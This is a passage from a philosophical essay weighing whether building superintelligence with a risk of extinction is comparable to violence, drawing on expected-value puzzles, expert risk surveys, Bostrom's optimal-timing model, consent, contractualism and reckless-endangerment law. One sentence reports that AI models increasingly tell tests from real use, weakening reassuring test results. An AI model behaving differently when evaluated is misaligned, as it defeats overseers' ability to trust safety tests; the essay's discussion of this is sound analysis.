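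Decision theorists have another defence of expected value that doesn't depend on gambles being repeated many times. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways will choose as if maximising the expected value of something. Their proof doesn't specify what that something is. A consistent person might count eight billion deaths as two hundred times as bad as 80 million, or only fifty times. That every death adds the same amount is a moral assumption, and quite a plausible one, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

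### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Häggström's worry about Pascal's Wager applies to expected value in general. If the possible loss is large enough, even an extremely small chance of it will outweigh everything else. Ignoring such chances is difficult to do consistently, though it may seem sensible.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a dying woman who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that would give her ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. This seems a good deal, so she accepts. He then offers a hundred years for another small cut in the probability, and she keeps accepting such swaps. After 50,000 of them, her ticket would give her an almost unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and she dies that night.

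Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of treating such cases has an unattractive result. They call it reckless to accept every swap. Refusing at some point, which they call timid, means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny drop in the odds. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first, which abandons a basic rule of consistent preference.

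Petra Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), examines theories that ignore probabilities below some limit. One difficulty for these theories is that any likely event can look unlikely if someone describes it in enough detail. For example, a 1% chance that AI causes extinction in the next thirty years averages less than one in a million per day. Someone who ignored probabilities below one in a million could therefore ignore the risk on every day, and so ignore the whole 1%.

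These puzzles are a serious problem for calculations that use probabilities like 10<sup>-30</sup>. They matter far less at 1% or 10%, because nobody thinks such probabilities are small enough to ignore. Most people who insure their houses against fire have less than a 1% chance of a serious fire in a given year. It is less clear whether one in a million is small enough to ignore, but the American safety goal for nuclear reactors covers yearly risks even smaller than that. So whether Pascal's problem affects the argument about AI depends mainly on whether the risk is 1% or more.

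Enormous estimates of the future population can also favour the builder. Suppose a company claims that its AI would raise humanity's chance of a long future by one in a million, perhaps by helping to prevent nuclear war. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people, that improvement is worth 10 billion expected lives. Taken literally, this calculation would justify sacrificing almost everyone alive today, provided enough people survived to have descendants. Anyone who uses such numbers to condemn a builder has to explain why the builder may not use them too.

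### Where the probabilities come from

An expected death toll is only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it. The ferret experiments show how wrong that probability can be, even though both sides based their estimates on real accidents. AI has never caused an extinction, so estimates of that risk come mostly from asking people how likely they think it is.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously over three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations carried on as usual. Of the five most severe risks, they gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as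 deception or weapons design. They put all 24 risks above 5% even if organisations took practical precautions.

Multiplying these percentages by a number of deaths would be a mistake, because a "catastrophe" in the study could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean losses of over $100 billion or severe damage to democracy, with no deaths. Some of the risks also overlap, so simply adding their percentages would be wrong too. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against how often such events happen.

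Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which would mean 240 million expected deaths. Aaron Scher reported a figure of 10% from a survey of AI researchers, which would mean 800 million.

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that policymakers should not use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from old craters and the laws of motion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction forecasts for AI have neither a suitable record nor a tested theory behind them, so a forecaster's 3% is a feeling expressed as a number. Their objection would apply equally to a reassuring estimate of 0.01%.

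They seem right that nobody should treat 3% as a measurement. But even a probability thirty times lower, 0.1%, means 8 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify confidence in a figure thousands of times lower than that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that evidence about AI's risks is slow to appear and hard to assess, and that waiting for conclusive data could leave society exposed to serious harm. It also reports that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so a reassuring test result may be weaker evidence than it seems. A builder who dismisses all forecasts of disaster as guesswork also can't rely on forecasts that the same AI will cure cancer.

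Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg make a related point about very low estimates in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound. The reader also has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

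P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Experts make mistakes much more often than once in a billion times, so the second half of the sum can easily be larger than the first. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's analysis is badly wrong, and that the true risk is then the lowest figure Lipsitch and Inglesby gave, 0.01% a year. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million a year, over 30,000 times Fouchier's figure. With a toll of 17 million, that means 17 expected deaths a year, almost all of them from the possibility that he made a mistake. A figure like 33 billion years is therefore hard to justify by argument alone, however careful the argument is.

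The formula doesn't make high estimates any more reliable. The true risk can hardly be much lower than a very low estimate, but it could easily be 1% when a flawed estimate puts it at 20%. The formula also needs a figure for how likely disaster is if the reasoning fails, and for AI that figure would be as much of a guess as the original estimate. So Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give good grounds to distrust a builder who claims the danger is negligible, but their argument doesn't support any particular estimate of its size.

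### Why a large expected loss does not make a norm

Suppose all these objections fail, and releasing a certain AI really does have 80 million expected deaths in the sense that matters. That would be an extremely grave act. But about 60 million people die each year, and if the same AI had a good enough chance of preventing most of those deaths for several years, it could be expected to save more than 80 million lives. On expected value alone, the builder should then release it, but a slightly lower chance of preventing those deaths would reverse that conclusion.

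Lipsitch and Inglesby reason in this way about the ferret experiments. They compare the benefits with what the same money could achieve in safer flu research, and conclude that the experiments probably aren't worth the danger. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) use a stricter-sounding test from the Nuremberg Code, the research ethics code that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. Under this test, an experiment that endangers human life must have benefits that sufficiently offset the risk and can't be obtained more safely. An experiment with no safer substitute could still pass if its benefits were large enough.

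The American government defends its ban by saying that the benefits of such research do not outweigh the risks. The ban looks more like a firm rule because it covers a whole class of experiments, but a scientist who showed that the benefits did outweigh the risks would undermine the reason for it. A norm against violence does not depend on this kind of comparison. A deontologist who forbids the operation in Transplant would still forbid it if it could save six patients instead of five.

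## Benefits, consent and the comparison with risky surgery

In Transplant, the surgeon kills one patient to save five others, whereas in ordinary surgery the patient who risks death is also the one who may be cured. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building superintelligence is more like ordinary surgery than Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live for several more months without an operation. Operating would greatly increase the risk of immediate death, but may give the patient many healthy years.

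The fatal illness in this analogy is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in the title of their book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help prevent wars and pandemics.

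Nicholas Decker reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He calls extinction "the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". But a murderer could say the same, since every murder victim would have died eventually. Murder is terrible largely because it takes away years of life, and Decker can't dismiss that loss, because extra years are the main thing he hopes to get from AI. He also thinks people are completely indifferent to death once they are dead. If that makes extinction less bad, it also makes dying at 80 for lack of a cure less bad. A good case for taking the risk therefore has to count the years people stand to gain and lose, as Bostrom does.

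### Building now or never

Suppose a person has 40 years left without the technology and would have 400 with it, but building it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. If she cares only about how many years she can expect to live, she should accept the risk whenever

(1 − *x*) × 400 > 40,

which means any risk below 90%.

Bostrom's own figures are 40 years and 1,400 years. He gets the second by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. With these figures, the limit rises to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%, still far above Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2%.

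These limits assume that every extra year is worth as much as the last. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that would double their remaining years or kill them immediately. If ten times as many years were worth only about three times as much to someone, her limit would fall from 90% to 68%. If all 360 extra years were worth only as much to her as ten ordinary years, it would fall to 20%. Bostrom also tries a mild version of this adjustment, based on health economics research, and finds that it favours more caution but doesn't change the overall conclusions.

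The benefit is also uncertain, even if nobody dies. If a safe launch gave this person only a one in four chance of living 400 years, and she would otherwise live for 40, she could expect 130 years from a safe launch, and her limit would be 69%. Only very pessimistic assumptions bring the limit down to a level most people would tolerate. Anyone who thinks a 69% risk of extinction is obviously unacceptable probably disagrees with how Bostrom measures the benefit, not just with his numbers.

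### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Suppose that a ten-year wait would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, but that one person in ten would die in the meantime. Acting now gives the average person 0.8 × 400 = 320 expected years. Waiting gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 400 = 324, plus about nine and a half years lived during the wait, so it is slightly better. If the wait cut the risk only to 15%, waiting would give about 316 years in total, and acting now would be better.

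Bostrom works out the best waiting time in general. He assumes that safety research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year. His formula then implies that the builder should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is a person's yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk is already below this level, the builder should launch immediately. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results.

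| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest wait in the table comes at a moderate rate of progress. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. In the second row, a builder who followed the formula would wait more than nine years and then launch with a chance of killing everyone that is higher than a player's chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette.

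Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest once researchers had a finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that a dangerous system would stay under its builder's control during the pause, and that the builder would be willing to stop. Bostrom says that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decisions.

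He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret programmes or hardening into a permanent ban, and says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular measure. One reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though his subheading added that a pause might make sense at the very end.

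### One operation on eight billion patients

The results vary widely between people, which the average does not show. The table below uses the same ten-year wait and the same fall in risk from 20% to 10%. It leaves out the years lived during the wait and is based on the assumption that the treatments would work equally well at any age.

| Chance of dying during the wait | Expected years if launched now | Expected years after the wait |
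|---|---|---|
| 1% (a healthy 20-year-old, roughly) | 320 | 356 |
| 10% | 320 | 324 |
| 40% (a 75-year-old, roughly) | 320 | 216 |

Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, since they have less time left or less to lose. This is why the 20-year-old should want to wait longer than the 75-year-old, who should not want to wait at all. A policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour launching sooner. He rejects the view that someone who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, which would favour the young and a later launch. He argues that old age seems unattractive now mainly because of illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to cure.

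In a hospital, the 75-year-old could have his operation this week and the 20-year-old could have hers in ten years. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone at once. So even if the average person gains from an early launch, the builder would have to explain to the 20-year-old why she must take a risk that suits someone else. This makes the case a little more like Transplant than Bostrom's analogy suggests, though she may still gain a great deal.

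Older people, who would gain most from an early launch on Bostrom's calculation, do not seem especially eager for one either. A poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 41% of American voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not match their self-interest. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, for example, or she may think AI is more dangerous than a younger person does. People can also be concerned about AI in general without having a view on when to launch superintelligence.

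### What the calculation leaves out

The largest omission from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is everyone who might live later. Bostrom says that he counts only people who already exist. The paper surprised many of his readers because his earlier work helped make future generations central to the debate about extinction. In a preface to the forum version, he says he set the other half of the analysis aside for future work "which might never get done".

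*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, which is much smaller than a person's yearly chance of dying. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction by 2100, with about ten percentage points of it due to AI. The rest comes to a little under 0.1% a year. If the earlier model is changed so that the only goal is for humanity to survive, and other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, the best wait in the 10% row of the table grows from 9 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to just under 1%.

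The difference arises because individuals die much sooner than species do. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles, which roughly matches Bostrom's numbers.

Decker argues for leaving out future people. Even a slight delay in conception would produce a different person, so nobody can say which people would exist in a world without AI, and it makes little sense to ask for their agreement. One reply is that replacing one set of future people with another is quite different from having none at all. This seems right, but the loss of people who never exist still adds little to the comparison with violence.

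People alive now may also care about more than how long they themselves live. The same reply to Decker casts doubt on whether a parent would accept dying with their child because nobody would be left to grieve. Bostrom thinks love for relatives may roughly cancel out, because people who want more time for their children's sake also have parents who are running out of time. A wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out. Bostrom and his critics on the forum disagree about how strong that wish is. He points out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, while one critic cites rules that require nuclear waste to stay sealed for hundreds of years. But a person can care less about future people than about her neighbours and still be horrified by the prospect of human extinction.

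The model also allows only two outcomes, a long and healthy life or death. Several readers objected that a small group might control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than dying. Others asked why medicine could not extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that medical progress would justify a longer wait. For example, if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the simple model's limit on acceptable risk would drop from 90% to 75%.

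### Surgery without consent

Suppose Bill's revolver came with a drug that would give Joe 400 years of life if the chamber turned out to be empty. Joe has 40 years left, so pulling the trigger would raise his expected remaining years to about 333. But Joe is asleep in the next room, and Bill could wake him and ask whether he accepts the risk.

The main reply to the surgery analogy concerns consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and may refuse even if the surgeon thinks that is foolish. The forum reader who expected people to misuse the paper also complained that it leaves the decision to a "utilitarian social planner" and gives the patient's own preferences no place. Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*, where he writes that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and thinks that this suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". *The Economics of p(doom)* also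 takes a planner's point of view. It examines what probability of disaster a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster growth.

A doctor who treats a patient without consent can be held liable even if the treatment helps. In a 1914 New York case, *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent "commits an assault". In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario court upheld damages against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness after a road accident. The blood had probably saved her life, but she carried a card refusing transfusions.

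So changing the example from a revolver to surgery does not by itself defeat the comparison with violence. But these rulings concern doctors who touched a patient's body, which a company does not do when it releases an AI model. As with the forum essay's story of eye surgery in an alley, only the person's right to decide which risks to take with her own life carries over to builders. Infringing this right can be a serious wrong without involving anything most people would call an attack.

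Cardozo made an exception to the consent requirement for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the surgeon can't wait. This exception gives builders little support. Heart disease may kill a patient tonight, and ageing kills many people every night, but most of the world's eight billion people are conscious and can be asked for consent. The main difficulty is that they will not all give the same answer.

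### A veto for everyone

Häggström doesn't think medical consent can simply be extended to technologies that affect the whole world. If every person could refuse, one refusal would stop a project, and almost no large project would go ahead. But a project that can go ahead despite some refusals does not have everyone's consent. He quotes Sven Ove Hansson, who objects to calling a procedure that allows this "informed consent" because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström thinks the closest existing parallel is geoengineering, deliberately altering the Earth's climate, which nobody could opt out of either.

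One could try to avoid the dilemma by giving people a veto only over large risks to their lives. Railways and vaccination campaigns affected millions of people but exposed each person to far less than a 1% chance of death. A veto with this limit would have stopped very few of the projects that have made people richer and healthier.

Even so, a single veto seems too strong. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying humanity, and a mission to deflect it would cut the risk to 1%, all of it from the mission itself. Letting one person stop the mission would be absurd. Bostrom would say that everyone is already in this position, because everyone is going to die. But the asteroid is a much easier case. Almost anyone who understood the danger would want the mission, and a safer one might not be possible before the asteroid arrived. Many people would rather live out a normal life than risk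 it for a chance to live 400 years, and they have time to wait for better odds.

People who want to take the risk can also object that they never consented to a ban. A man dying of cancer, for example, was not asked whether he would give up a possible cure. The usual reply is that a surgeon who declines to operate does not assault the patient. This reply works well for a developer who chooses not to build the technology, but less well for a government that stops others from building it, because the government takes an option away from the man. His complaint is legitimate, but it does not show that he may endanger his neighbours to get the cure, just as a sick man may not try a treatment that could poison the whole street.

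### Authorisation by vote

Häggström proposes a democratic alternative. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In his reply to Bostrom, he asks for consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

A vote does not turn the losers' refusal into consent. If 51% of a town voted to test a dangerous drug on everyone, the other 49% would still be entitled to refuse it. But democracies do sometimes impose serious risks on people who voted against them. Many have conscripted young men, some of whom died in wars they opposed. Defenders of conscription usually appeal to an urgent common danger and a fair procedure for choosing who must serve. A builder who had won a vote could make a similar argument, but a company that releases its product without a vote has not submitted to any such procedure.

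Who gets to vote is also a problem. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly everyone whom an American company puts at risk. Children can't vote, and they have the most years of ordinary life to lose. Bostrom has the opposite worry, that the launch may never come. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each generation of them may have good reason to wait a few more decades.

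Voters would also have to know what they were voting on. Since 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts respondents as aware of the danger from AI only if they name AI, or something similar such as robots, unprompted. A vote by people who had never connected AI with extinction could hardly show that they accepted the risk.

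### What polls say the public would accept

When the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and this one did not mention any downside of waiting. The questions that made people choose between two policies are more informative. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, but they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Most of these voters seem to want AI development to continue under strict conditions. That is compatible with the late pause Bostrom recommends, but not with his tolerance for high risks.

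*Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports an earlier survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Two-thirds of respondents thought that advanced AI would probably cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

People may give AI low priority without being relaxed about its dangers. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, 27% thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reports the poll under the headline *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. "Don't care" seems too strong, because a person can think that a disaster is likely and still worry more about the rent, especially if she sees no way to prevent it. *From Catastrophic to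 Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction moved them to act less than any other theme, while dangers to jobs and children moved them most. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to relate extinction to their own lives. If so, their weak response does not show that they consent to the risk, just as a patient does not agree to an operation by avoiding thinking about it.

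None of these questions was about how large a chance of extinction people would accept in return for a much longer life, which is the choice in Bostrom's model. Häggström doubts that most people would name even 1%. He expects them to dismiss the question as crazy.

### What people would agree to if asked

Decker is more optimistic. He believes everyone now alive would accept "some risk of death in exchange for immortality", and notes that people already risk their lives every day for lesser pleasures.

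Decker may be right if the risk is one in a million, but "some risk" could also mean 20%. One of his readers would treat a 1% risk very differently from a 50% risk, and suspects that the average person would refuse even 1%. Most of the everyday risks Decker mentions are also ones people choose for themselves. A climber who accepts a risk of falling has not agreed to let a stranger cut her rope, even if the stranger would pay her well for surviving.

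Appealing to what people would have agreed to is also a problem in general. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". If a shopkeeper takes money from a customer's wallet and leaves a good coat in its place, the fact that she would have bought the coat does little to justify taking the money. Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious because they can't ask, and the Ontario case shows that even then they must respect a refusal they know about. But builders can ask at least some of the people they endanger, and the polls suggest that many of those people would want proof of safety first.

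### Risks that nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualism is a moral theory that tries to justify acts to each person without giving each person a veto. T. M. Scanlon set out the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an act is wrong if every principle that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A person may reject a principle because of what it would do to her, but her objection fails if every alternative would be worse for someone else. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time, so small benefits to millions of people do not together outweigh one person's death.

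Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each of them with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of recovering completely and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand children would almost certainly die if everyone got it. The first vaccine seems right if we compare outcomes, because those thousand children have a much stronger complaint than a child with a limp. But Frick thinks the choice should depend on each child's prospects before anyone knows who will die, and the second vaccine gives every child better prospects. If doctors already knew which thousand children would die, he would reject the second vaccine, because those children would have nothing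 to gain from it.

A contractualist who judges by outcomes, but takes account of how likely they are, may object less to launching AI than to giving the second vaccine. That vaccine is almost certain to leave some child dead, whereas a launch with a 1% risk of extinction would probably kill nobody. Delay has more certain victims, since about 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait and an earlier launch might have saved many of them.

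Judging by prospects also seems to favour the builder, because launching now raises everyone's expected years from 40 to 320 in the simple model. But Scanlon's test requires comparing a principle with its alternatives, and never building is only one of them. The 20-year-old can object to launching now because she would have 36 more expected years if everyone waited, while the 75-year-old can object to waiting because he would lose 104. His loss is larger in expected years, but she could answer that a failed launch would take perhaps sixty ordinary years from her and only about twelve from him, and that the 400-year lifespan has not yet been shown to be achievable. Contractualism has no exact method for comparing these complaints. Both of them could reject a rule that let a builder skip a few weeks of safety work, since neither would gain much from launching that much sooner.

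Frick's approach also explains how a launch differs from Transplant. The healthy patient in Transplant has nothing to gain from the operation and is certain to die, so the surgeon can't justify it to him. If a launch improves each person's prospects, the builder is not sacrificing anyone for the sake of others, as most violence does. But this defence depends on the benefits reaching almost everyone who bears the risk. Suppose the new treatments went only to people who could pay for them, and a farmer with 40 years left could not. A launch with a 20% risk of extinction would then cut his expected years from 40 to 32 and give him nothing in return. He could reasonably reject it, however many centuries it might add to other people's lives.

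## Intention, recklessness and what builders believe

The most common objection to the comparison is that a violent person aims at harm, while a builder hopes to avoid it. An AI company whose model never hurts anyone has got what it wanted, unlike a would-be murderer whose victim survives. Coady and Finlay both count an act as violent only if it is intended to harm, and the builders of peaceful technologies don't intend harm. Their lack of intent may mean that what they do shouldn't be called violent, but it doesn't settle how bad it is. People can do terrible things without meaning to, and courts sometimes treat unintended killings as murder.

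### Harm that people foresee but do not intend

Philosophers who think intention matters often rely on the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic theologians developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It permits an act that has both a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one, and the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

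The usual illustration compares two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill children in the school next door. The other bombs the school, hoping that grief will make the enemy surrender. The same number of children die, but only the first pilot can appeal to double effect, because the second uses the children's deaths as a means to the surrender.

Most builders resemble the first pilot. No AI company needs anyone to die for its product to succeed. The builder's position looks slightly better than the pilot's, because the pilot is sure that children will die. The ferret experiments are a harder case, because the scientists deliberately made a virus spread more easily. But they intended only to create something dangerous, and a dangerous virus harms nobody while it stays in a sealed cabinet. Makers of nuclear weapons go further, because they intend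 the weapons to be able to kill and usually expect someone to stand ready to use them.

A builder with peaceful aims can meet the second and third conditions quite easily, and also the first, unless building is wrong in itself, as the critics argue. The fourth condition is much harder to meet. Just as a pilot may not kill a school full of children to destroy a garden shed, a builder may not take a 10% risk of extinction for a slightly better chatbot. Double effect answers the charge that the builder is using people's deaths, but it does not settle the disputes about benefits and consent.

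In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that the doctrine asks too little of soldiers, because they can avoid aiming at civilians without giving anything up. He thought soldiers must also try to reduce the danger to civilians and accept some extra danger to themselves. A builder's equivalent would be to give up money or time, for example by delaying a profitable model until outsiders have tested it. This seems a much better test of good will than whether the builder hopes to avoid disaster, since practically everyone does.

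Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that intentions affect what a person may do. In *Self-Defense* (1991) she found it absurd that a pilot should decide whether he may drop his bombs by examining his own intentions. It would be just as odd for a regulator to approve an AI model after checking that the chief executive meant well. Intentions seem to matter when we judge the person, and someone who released the model hoping to kill people would be a monster. But the people exposed to the risk need the same protection whether or not the person releasing the model means well.

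### How criminal law treats recklessness

The *Model Penal Code* (American Law Institute, 1985) is a model statute that the Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, adopted in 1962. It influenced, to varying degrees, the new criminal codes that 34 American states enacted over the next two decades. It distinguishes four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly if they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. A person is reckless if they "consciously disregard" a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation. A person is negligent if they are unaware of such a risk but should have known about it.

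The Code's homicide provisions, reprinted in H2O's *Appendix* (part of a free online casebook), class both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. Even if the company in the earlier drinking-water example wanted only cleaner water, it would know that deaths were practically certain, so it would be guilty of murder unless it had a special defence. An AI builder who takes a single 1% gamble with everyone's life is not certain that anyone will die, so recklessness is the most serious of the four states of mind that fits.

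Reckless killing is normally manslaughter under the Code, but it becomes murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". This idea is older than the Code. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave the example of a man who coolly fires a gun into a crowd and kills someone, whoever it happens to be.

In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered a death from a game of Russian roulette. One evening in February 1945, James Malone, 17, and his friend William Long, 13, were sitting at the lunch counter of a dairy store in Lancaster. Malone had a revolver loaded with one cartridge. He suggested a game of "Russian Poker", and Long told him to go ahead. Malone held the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the bullet, and Long died two days later.

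Malone said he had loaded the chamber next to the firing position and did not expect the gun to go off. The jury accepted that he did not intend to kill his friend but convicted him of second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced him to five to ten years in prison. The higher court upheld the conviction, holding that malice can consist in an "uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others". Malone's lack of motive and his remorse made no difference.

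The court put the chance of harm at "at least sixty per cent", presumably by dividing three pulls by five chambers. That is far higher than most estimates of the risk from AI, but the verdict probably didn't depend on it. Few people would think Malone innocent if the first pull, which had only a one in five chance of firing, had killed Long. A low probability also matters less when the act has no serious purpose, as Bill's game with 100,000 revolvers suggested. Malone's act was almost entirely pointless, whereas a builder can at least name a purpose.

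### Crimes of pure risk

Malone's murder conviction required a death. If he had stopped after the second pull, the charge would have been much less serious. He could not have been guilty of attempted murder under the later Code, because recklessness is not enough for that charge without a purpose to kill or a belief that the act will kill.

The Code deals with pure risks in separate provisions, one of which makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly endanger another person. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* adopts this provision. It covers conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury" and sets a maximum sentence of two years. The New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree* makes it a felony to recklessly create a "grave risk of death" in circumstances that show "depraved indifference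 to human life", even if nobody dies.

Another provision, "causing or risking catastrophe", is closer to the builder's case. Pennsylvania's version, given in LegalFix's *Section 3302*, covers catastrophes caused by explosion, fire, flood, poison gas, radioactive material and similar forces or substances, or by "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Recklessly causing a catastrophe is a second-degree felony, and recklessly creating the risk of one is a third-degree felony with a maximum sentence of seven years. The Model Penal Code itself makes creating the risk only a misdemeanor. The model jury instructions in New Jersey Courts' *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005) quote a similar law, under which the person is guilty "even if no such injury or damage occurs".

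Hawaii also punishes endangerment more heavily when someone uses "widely dangerous means". According to the official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Reckless endangering in the second degree*, this is because a person who could cause widespread destruction is much more dangerous to society than one who threatens only a few people. This is roughly the reasoning behind counting expected deaths, although the felony doesn't depend on exact numbers.

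ELR's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) summarises a case in which Pennsylvania's highest court upheld convictions for risking a catastrophe. The defendants had poured huge quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. Government workers contained much of the pollution, but the court held that this was irrelevant because the crime lay in creating the risk. It also held that prosecutors did not have to prove the exact size of the risk. Three of the seven judges dissented because they thought the evidence did not show that the defendants had foreseeably put the public in danger of a catastrophe.

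These laws weaken the claim that others have no grounds to object to a risk that harms no one. But the penalties suggest that legislators do not regard creating a risk as equal to killing. Third-degree murder, which now covers cases like Malone's in Pennsylvania, carries up to 40 years in prison, nearly six times the maximum for risking a catastrophe. So someone who recklessly and fatally shoots one person can receive a far longer sentence than someone who recklessly endangers a whole city that escapes unharmed. It is unclear whether this reflects a moral judgement, or whether lawmakers may be reluctant to impose long sentences when no one has died and experts disagree about the danger.

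### What prosecutors would have to prove

The table applies the main elements of these crimes to a laboratory studying dangerous viruses and to a company trying to build superintelligence.

| Element | Virus laboratory | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the risk | Usually yes | Yes, for those who admit it |
| Substantial risk | Disputed | Yes at 10%, but estimates differ widely |
| Unjustifiable risk | Disputed | Disputed |
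| Gross deviation from lawful conduct | Unlikely if it follows accepted safety rules | Unclear, with few settled rules to compare |
| Dangerous means | Probably | Only under "any other means" |
| A death (for murder) | Not unless the virus kills someone | Not unless the AI kills someone |

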